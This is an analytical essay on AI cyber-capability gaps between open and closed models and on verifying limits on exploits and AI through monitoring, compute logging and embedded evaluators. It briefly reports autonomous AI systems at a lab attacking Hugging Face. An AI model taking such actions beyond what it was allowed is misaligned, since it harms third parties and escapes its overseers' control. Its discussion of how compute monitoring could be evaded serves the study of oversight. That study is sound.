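The lag in cybersecurity has probably narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured 6 to 10 months. The October figure appears to show it widening because it counts back from October, even though GLM-5.3 was older than that. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counting from late August gives a lag of about four to six months.

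### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of test can make a gap appear or disappear. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two closed models show how much:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| Fixing reported software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
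| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Building exploits for known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |

All three models answer nearly every mathematics question correctly, so that test no longer distinguishes them. On exploits, GLM-5.2 scores just over a third as high as Mythos Preview.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, or the questions can end up in its training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that Z.ai could not have trained on. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Tuning is a likely reason, although the private tests may cover skills that open-weight models are worse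 at.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave observers two very different impressions within a week. In July it beat leading American models at building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) drew the conclusion in its title. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

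Moonshot had nearly caught up in web design, but the British and American institutes then found that it still trailed in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the institutes gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. It never ran code of its own choosing, which the leading models did for 20 of the flaws on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leaders, though it completed the attack once in ten attempts.

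Unreleased models distort the estimates in either direction. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier in private. If an American company keeps a model private for three months and its Chinese rival publishes at once, the real lag is three months longer than the public one. But Chinese companies also withhold capabilities. Moonshot says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so it may have a more capable version of its own.

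### How long Mythos was ahead

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later, on 23 April. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 percent of a set of difficult hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits, scoring 57.2 percent to GPT-5.5's 40.7 percent.

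OpenAI almost certainly began training GPT-5.5 long before it heard of Mythos. Anthropic's lead on the puzzles was short because a rival was already close, and restricting access to Mythos could not have prolonged that lead.

In May Microsoft described MDASH, a system of more than 100 AI agents running on several models. Some agents look for flaws, others debate whether an attacker could use them, and others try to trigger them. The system found 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. This is good evidence that Microsoft had a strong bug-finding system within about five weeks of the Mythos announcement, but weaker evidence that it had caught up independently, because it was among those with access to Mythos.

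Open-weight developers took longer. GLM-5.3 came within five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Kimi K3.1 Pro then performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a June model, on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It did so even though Moonshot had tried to weaken the published model's hacking skills. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview, open-weight developers took at most seven months to match Preview at this kind of attack. AISI thinks the open-weight lag has broadly held since July.

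### Whether small models could already do it

AISLE, a European security start-up, argued that Mythos's lead was much smaller to begin with. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave small, cheap open-weight models the code containing the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reported that they recovered much of the same analysis. He concluded that the advantage comes from the system around a model, including the security expertise that people build into it.

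The objection is that AISLE had pointed the models to the relevant code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A model that always flags the flawed function, but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones, looks perfect if it is given only the flawed one. If it scans the whole program, it produces about 1,000 warnings, and someone has to work out which one is real.

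Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested how much the hints mattered. No existing model found the flaw correctly when given a wider stretch of code. The models came closer when given only the function that contained the flaw, but none found it reliably. They did find it reliably when the prompt described how that particular flaw worked, but this is of little help in finding an unknown one.

In *System Over Model*, Fort accepted that the first test had given the models the right snippet and leading context. AISLE then built a simple scanner and ran it with cheap models over the entire kernels of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD operating systems. The scanner found real bugs without being told where to look. That answers much of the objection, but the cost still depends on the number of false alarms. The same uncertainty applies to Mythos. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier's website,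 pointed out that Anthropic had not published the false-alarm rate of Mythos's unfiltered output.

Fort later claimed in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's full system matches Mythos at finding zero-days, and that the software's maintainers confirmed every finding. AISLE has a commercial interest in the claim. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that the system combines proprietary models with specially trained open-weight ones, so its success does not prove that small models are enough.

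Other evidence also suggests that Mythos's lead in finding bugs was modest. After the test on curl's heavily searched code, Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was significantly better than earlier AI tools, according to *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026). Rival Security found that one of Mythos's best-known discoveries, a flaw in FreeBSD, closely resembled one that programmers had patched in 2007. Other models trained on public code could have learned the same pattern.

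However, finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Mythos Preview's lead is much better documented in building exploits than in finding flaws, and small models' ability to recognise a bug is weak evidence against its lead in building exploits.

### How the two kinds of loss differ

An exploit for a ministry's gateway keeps its full value until the ministry installs the patch, then loses all of it in a day. An AI lead usually shrinks in smaller steps. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, while the best open-weight score rose from about 24 percent in June to 32 percent in July. That cut Mythos Preview's lead from about 33 points to 25.

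The contrast is less sharp for a whole arsenal, which usually shrinks gradually, or for an exploit whose targets are slow to patch. An AI lead can also disappear in a day if a rival releases a better model. The state that was overtaken can keep using its old model, but the rival's model may put its systems in danger.

A state's overall lead in cyber operations combines both patterns. Patches disable its exploits, but its analysts keep their skills while rivals train analysts of their own. The state could therefore stay ahead after losing many exploits, or fall behind without losing any if a rival improved faster.

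### Whether the real lead is longer

Besides unreleased models, American developers have far more computing power than Chinese developers. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. More chips help a developer train the next model and let a state run more copies of the one it has.

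Suppose each run of a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, and the runs are independent. A state that can run the model 100 times has a 63 percent chance of finding the flaw, while one that can run the same model 700 times has a 99.9 percent chance. A public score measured with a fixed budget would be the same for both states. However, the national shares include chips that companies use for ordinary business, so they overstate what either government could quickly turn to hacking.

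The lead may also be shorter than it looks. Open-weight models are cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Distillation can help developers of open-weight models catch up, and a well-designed system such as AISLE's may get more out of a weaker model.

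The public lag is probably most useful for predicting what criminals and small states will have, since many of them depend on published weights. It is a poorer guide to the balance between the United States and China, because either government may have access to models that nobody else has tested.

### Why the rates have no common unit

RAND's 6.9 years is about 12 to 20 times as long as AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, but the two periods end in different events, so the ratio doesn't show how much more slowly exploits decay than AI leads. RAND measured the time until a flaw became public, which ends the exploit's secrecy and usually leads to a patch. AISI's lag ends when an open-weight model performs as well as a closed one, and both models remain useful after that.

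The closest equivalent for exploits would be the time until a rival finds the same flaw, but this can't be measured if the rival keeps its discovery secret. Nobody knows whether a rise from 165 to 171 on an AI index lets an attacker into twice as many networks or hardly any more.

A better unit might be the number of defended systems a state can enter for a fixed cost. Researchers could take 100 test systems and repeat the count every few months:

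| What the state relies on | State, January | Rival, January | State, July | Rival, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 40 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| An AI model | 40 | 10 | 40 | 25 |

In these invented results, the state's lead falls from 30 systems to 15 in both cases. With exploits, it falls because the state can enter fewer systems, and with the AI model, because the rival can enter more. AISI's simulated networks are a step towards such a test, but they have no active defenders. A realistic version would also need owners who install patches between counts.

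## One-time declarations and continuous monitoring

States that agree to limit a weapon need a way to learn what the other side has. A one-time declaration lists what a state holds on a given date, while continuous monitoring tracks changes as they happen, through observation or reporting. Exploits expire and leads in AI can shrink within months, so a one-time declaration of either goes out of date quickly. Frequent reports would help, but each side also has to check that the reports are true, which is harder.

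### How New START kept track of missiles

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia used both methods. It took effect in February 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, and notified each other of changes in between.

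The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the treaty's monitoring rules. A database recorded the number, type and location of the weapons, and each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia had to give notice 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left the Votkinsk factory and again when it arrived, which helped American satellites follow it. The treaty also allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year. On ten of these, inspectors could visit a base with deployed weapons, choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

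Because the inspectors chose which missile to check, even a few visits a year had a good chance of exposing cheating over time. Suppose that a state secretly puts extra warheads on 5 percent of its missiles, and inspectors check ten missiles at random each year. They have a 40 percent chance of finding a violation in the first year and a 92 percent chance within five years. A missile without an identifier would also be clear evidence of cheating. These methods suit large objects that stay in service for decades, differ visibly from their neighbours and work as well after an inspection as before.

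Over ten years the two sides carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices, according to buzb.uz's *New START expires*. At about seven notices a day, the treaty relied heavily on continuous reporting even though missiles change slowly. A state that gained 20 exploits and lost 20 each year would need to send only 40 notices a year. Without them, between 7 and 39 percent of a list could expire before the next twice-yearly exchange, depending on how long exploits last. High turnover is therefore more a reason for prompt notices than a reason against reporting. The notices would contain mistakes, since a holder often doesn't know that an exploit has stopped working, but the bigger problem is that nobody could check them.

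Even a good reporting system lasts only as long as both governments want it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped sending data and notices, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the main limits informally.

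### Why an exploit may not survive inspection

Suppose a state declares 40 exploits and a rival's inspectors ask to see one. If the state shows them the code, they learn which flaw it uses. Their government can then have the flaw fixed, or copy the exploit and use it against a third country. Checking the declaration therefore ends the state's exclusive use of the exploit and can make the exploit useless.

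Demonstrating an exploit without handing over its code wouldn't help much. If the inspectors bring their own gateway, they can record what happens in its memory and use that to find the flaw, much as Buckeye may have rebuilt the NSA's tools from recorded traffic. If the state supplies the gateway, it could have planted the flaw itself.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they know a secret without revealing it. A state might use one to show inspectors that it can take over a particular program. But the inspectors would have to know which program the proof was about, and now that AI models can search code for flaws, that could be enough for them to find the flaw.

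Spot checks can also make the inspected exploits useless. A state that shows inspectors ten of its 40 exploits could lose a quarter of its stock, whereas inspecting ten of 700 missiles leaves all 700 in working order. Someone who wants disarmament may welcome that loss, but a state that expects to lose whatever it shows will declare its worst exploits and hide the rest.

### Comparing stocks without revealing them

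A neutral body could read every state's list of flaws and keep it secret. Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *EXTRUST*, doubt that all states would accept such a body, even within the United Nations. They propose using cryptography instead. Their system, ExTRUST, finds flaws that at least two states hold, so that those states can consider disclosing them, and keeps the others hidden.

The proposal assumes that a state knows an undisclosed flaw also endangers its own computers. It also assumes that a state is more willing to give up a flaw once another state has it too, because the exploit may no longer work against that other state, and because a patch would protect the first state's systems and deprive everyone else of the exploit. The design does not rely on trust between participants and is meant to work even if all but one try to cheat.

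Each state first describes its flaws in a standard form that gives the product and version, the class of weakness, and the function (a named piece of the program) where the flaw lies. It then computes a hash of each description, so two states with identical descriptions get the same hash.

In their first prototype, Reinhold and colleagues put these codes on a shared ledger that every participant could read. This turned out to be unsafe, because a rival can hash its own guesses and look for them on the ledger. A rival interested in one version of a program with 10,000 functions would have to try only about 5 million of the roughly 2⁸¹ possible descriptions, one for each pairing of a function with one of about 500 classes of weakness. A laptop could do this in seconds without the ledger's owner knowing.

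The second version uses multi-party computation, a family of methods that let several parties calculate a result from their secret data without showing the data to each other. It works as follows:

1. The states find out how long the longest list is. Those with shorter lists add random dummy codes until all the lists are the same length.
2. Each state sorts its codes and gives every one two random keys, one for "match" and one for "no match".
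3. The states' computers jointly merge the lists into a single sorted list that none of them can read. Identical codes end up next to each other.
4. The computation compares neighbours. It selects the "match" key for a code that has a twin and the "no match" key for one that doesn't.
5. It shuffles the selected keys and shows them to everyone. The keys are random numbers, so each state recognises only its own.

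In the gateway example, the agency would learn that someone else has the same flaw. If three or more states take part, it wouldn't learn who. It could then report the flaw to the maker, though the system wouldn't require it to.

Reinhold and colleagues have not tried this on real lists of flaws. They estimated its speed by running a random calculation of equal size on five servers, with artificial delays to imitate long distances. The estimated times in minutes are:

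| Flaws on the longest list | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

Speed is clearly no obstacle for a handful of states that compare their lists once a week.

The descriptions are a weaker point because two experts who find the same flaw may classify it differently, and then the system misses the match. Reinhold and colleagues accept missed matches in order to avoid false ones, because a false match could lead a state to give up a flaw that nobody else had. They leave it to future work to test whether experts in different countries would independently write the same description. If a product's source code is secret, the shipped program may not contain the function's name, in which case each analyst has to invent one.

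A state could also cheat by guessing at a flaw and entering it as its own. A match would show that somebody else holds the flaw, and the false entry could also lead the real holder to give it up. The second version of ExTRUST makes guessing much slower than a search on a laptop, since every guess takes up an entry that the state cannot withdraw, but a state could still make a few well-informed guesses.

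An honest match might also lead a state to attack first and disclose afterwards. The state would learn from the match that its exploit will probably expire sooner than expected, and in Axelrod and Iliev's model, lower persistence is a reason to use an exploit now.

The system would also leave most of each arsenal intact. If two states hold 138 exploits each and share a tenth of them, disclosing the shared ones would remove about 14 from each arsenal, or about eight months' supply at 20 acquisitions a year. Exploits that only one state holds, which are the most useful to it, would stay secret.

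Above all, ExTRUST cannot show that a list is complete. A state can leave out its best exploits, and the dummy codes hide even the number it has entered. If investigators catch an attacker using a zero-day, a participant can partially check for omissions by entering that flaw and seeing whether it matches anything. But if nothing matches, the attacker may not have been a participant, may have acquired the flaw since the last comparison, or may have described it differently. ExTRUST could slightly reduce the number of dangerous flaws in the world, which is all Reinhold and colleagues designed it to do, but it could not verify a treaty that limits how many exploits a state may hold.

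### Why a declaration about AI goes stale

An inspector can test an AI model for a month without changing how it works. The owner worries instead that the inspector will learn something that helps someone else build a similar model.

This already affects what inspectors can publish. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

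A model is still easier to inspect than an exploit. An evaluator can measure how well a model hacks by giving it tasks, without seeing its weights or learning how the company trained it. It is much harder to verify an exploit without learning the secret that makes it work.

A declaration about AI goes out of date mainly because of what happens elsewhere. Suppose a state lists every developer in the world that can train a model with a certain level of hacking skill. The list is soon too short, since open-weight models catch up within months and each new model needs less computing power than an older one of equal ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers connected with Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, is the source of an estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take

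10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

operations *t* years from now. The table shows what this means for someone who wants to finish the training in 90 days. It assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 1.3 megawatts |
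| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

A rule that applied only to training runs above 10²⁶ operations would, a year later, miss models that reached the same ability with fewer operations. To keep up, regulators would have to halve the threshold about every four and a half months.

The sixfold rate may not hold for small projects. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help a lot in large training runs and very little in small ones. If so, the bottom rows of the table make the task look easier than it is.

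But the threshold is already too high to catch some leading models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power, since developers may need less of it than the planners assumed (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models probably used more, and that the important question is how much computing the dangerous abilities require. That is a fair answer for this year's models, but by the arithmetic above it will hold for only a year or two.

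### What monitors could watch

Chips are the input to an AI model that most resembles missiles. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, a chip can carry an identifier, and a data centre with tens of thousands of them needs a power supply that is hard to hide. An agreement could require one notice when a batch leaves the factory and another when it reaches its data centre, as New START did for missiles from Votkinsk.

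A monitor who knows where the chips are still does not know what they are being used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job that runs on its chips, recording the user, time, chip type, and model or code involved. The company would sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, checking for misuse and developing more capable models. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not make models more capable. An outside auditor would check the result. In their example, a company that had agreed to slow down would cut the share of computing it uses to develop new capabilities from about two-thirds to 20 percent.

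Dean and Larsen think a company under pressure to cheat could defeat the basic scheme by misclassifying work or using computers elsewhere. They believe auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with extra measures. That is accurate enough to show whether a company has slowed down overall. But if auditors missed 6 percent of the work on a million chips, the missed work would equal the output of 60,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days.

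A monitor could also track what the models can do. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

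Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons why it is a poor basis for a limit. It does not register what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning. A company can change the figure by altering its training or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives figures that illustrate the first problem:

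| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index ranks the four models quite differently than loss does. By loss alone, GPT-4.5 looks the most capable, and GPT-4o and o1 look equal. Caputo had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that new AI laws largely assumed progress would come from larger pretraining.

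Kaplan would rather track several measures together, including a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a similar set that includes how computing power is divided. Manipulating all of these at once would be harder than manipulating one. But the figures come from inside the company, so someone from outside has to be there to check them.

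### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside testers used to see a model mostly just before its public release, so their tests, like any one-time declaration, covered only one moment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing then is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and because the risk depends on the company's precautions as well as on the model. Earlier this year OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Apollo says that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

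Anthropic announced a more continuous arrangement in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six METR staff now have employee-like access, with company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their staff. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot block METR's reports. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

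OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit with access to a handful of models. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

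NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' view that this fell well short of the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

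A visit of six weeks or four months is closer to a long inspection than to continuous monitoring. The agreements are voluntary. They inform the public about a company's risks, which is easier than assuring a rival government that a state is keeping its word. These arrangements do show that outsiders can work inside a laboratory for weeks or months and still publish criticism. METR's pilot at OpenAI comes closest to monitoring a training run, since its first task is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

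### Objections to close monitoring

Companies themselves object on grounds of secrecy, and METR's redacted report shows how much secrecy can keep from readers. One reply is to let one group see the evidence and another see only the conclusions. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a redacted version. Between states, a neutral agency could receive the full version, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency did for the Iran nuclear deal. Governments would still have to trust the agency's staff and its computer security.

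Cost seems a weaker objection. Six evaluators at each of ten laboratories would be 60 people. Logging every job on every chip would take much more work, but companies presumably record much of this already to bill customers and allocate their chips.

Intrusion is a more serious problem, because an evaluator who can read internal messages will see private conversations and customers' business. Dean and Larsen's logs omit the text of conversations for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep it, so auditors would know less about what those customers were doing. Armies and intelligence agencies would object even more strongly to a foreign evaluator bringing a laptop into their buildings. They might accept a count of chips and electricity, which would reveal much less but also provide weaker evidence.

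Hidden sites are the hardest problem. A monitor could plausibly notice a secret data centre that draws 45 megawatts, but after three years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, the same training run would fit in a room with 150 chips. Tracking every chip from the factory would help, but it would miss chips sold before tracking began. Another reply is that a small hidden project would produce only a model that was at the frontier three years earlier, and software makers would have had three years to fix the flaws such a model can find. This is reassuring for up-to-date phones, but much less so for factory controllers and old routers.

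Monitors could respond by watching smaller and smaller sites. Each step would add cost and intrusion, and eventually they would be inspecting universities and ordinary businesses. Monitoring computing power may therefore work best for the newest and largest models, for a limited time.

### Limits that don't require a count

States could agree to limit how they use cyber weapons rather than which ones they own. They might promise not to attack hospitals or power grids, or not to release code that spreads by itself. A victim can notice a violation such as a blackout without inspecting anyone's arsenal. Working out who caused it can take months, but governments sometimes reach a shared answer, as agencies from 13 countries did in their joint warning about Chinese hackers. Dean and Larsen propose a similar limit for AI, restricting what a company does with its chips rather than how many it has.

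Such rules are less effective against quiet preparation for an attack. An intruder who has entered a power company's network to spy may be able to shut it down later, and a break-in for spying looks much the same as one for sabotage.

A deadline for disclosure would regulate conduct and also shrink arsenals. Consider a state that acquires 20 exploits a year, with a mean life of 6.9 years. If it had to report every flaw to the software's maker within a year of finding it, it would hold about 19 exploits at a time instead of 138. No one could verify compliance directly, and a state that was never caught could ignore the rule. But when an exploit came to light, investigators could sometimes find out how long its owner had used it. The NSA had EternalBlue for five years, which would have clearly violated the rule.

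The other alternative is to limit the capacity to produce or use a weapon. New START did this in part by limiting launchers but not missiles in storage, because a stored missile is of little use without a launcher. The equivalent for exploits would be a cap on the number of developers a state employs or on what it spends with brokers. But finding flaws involves the same work whether the aim is to fix them or to keep them, so a government could call nearly all of its researchers defenders.

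For AI, chips could be the equivalent of the launchers. A cap on computing power might slow the training of new models, and monitors could verify the cap at large sites. But it would do little to limit the supply of exploits, because searching for flaws takes far less computing than training. Epoch AI's tests with an open-weight model produced working exploits for recently fixed Firefox flaws at roughly $1,000 each. Even if a new zero-day cost 100 times as much, a state could produce 20 a year for $2 million with a model it already had.
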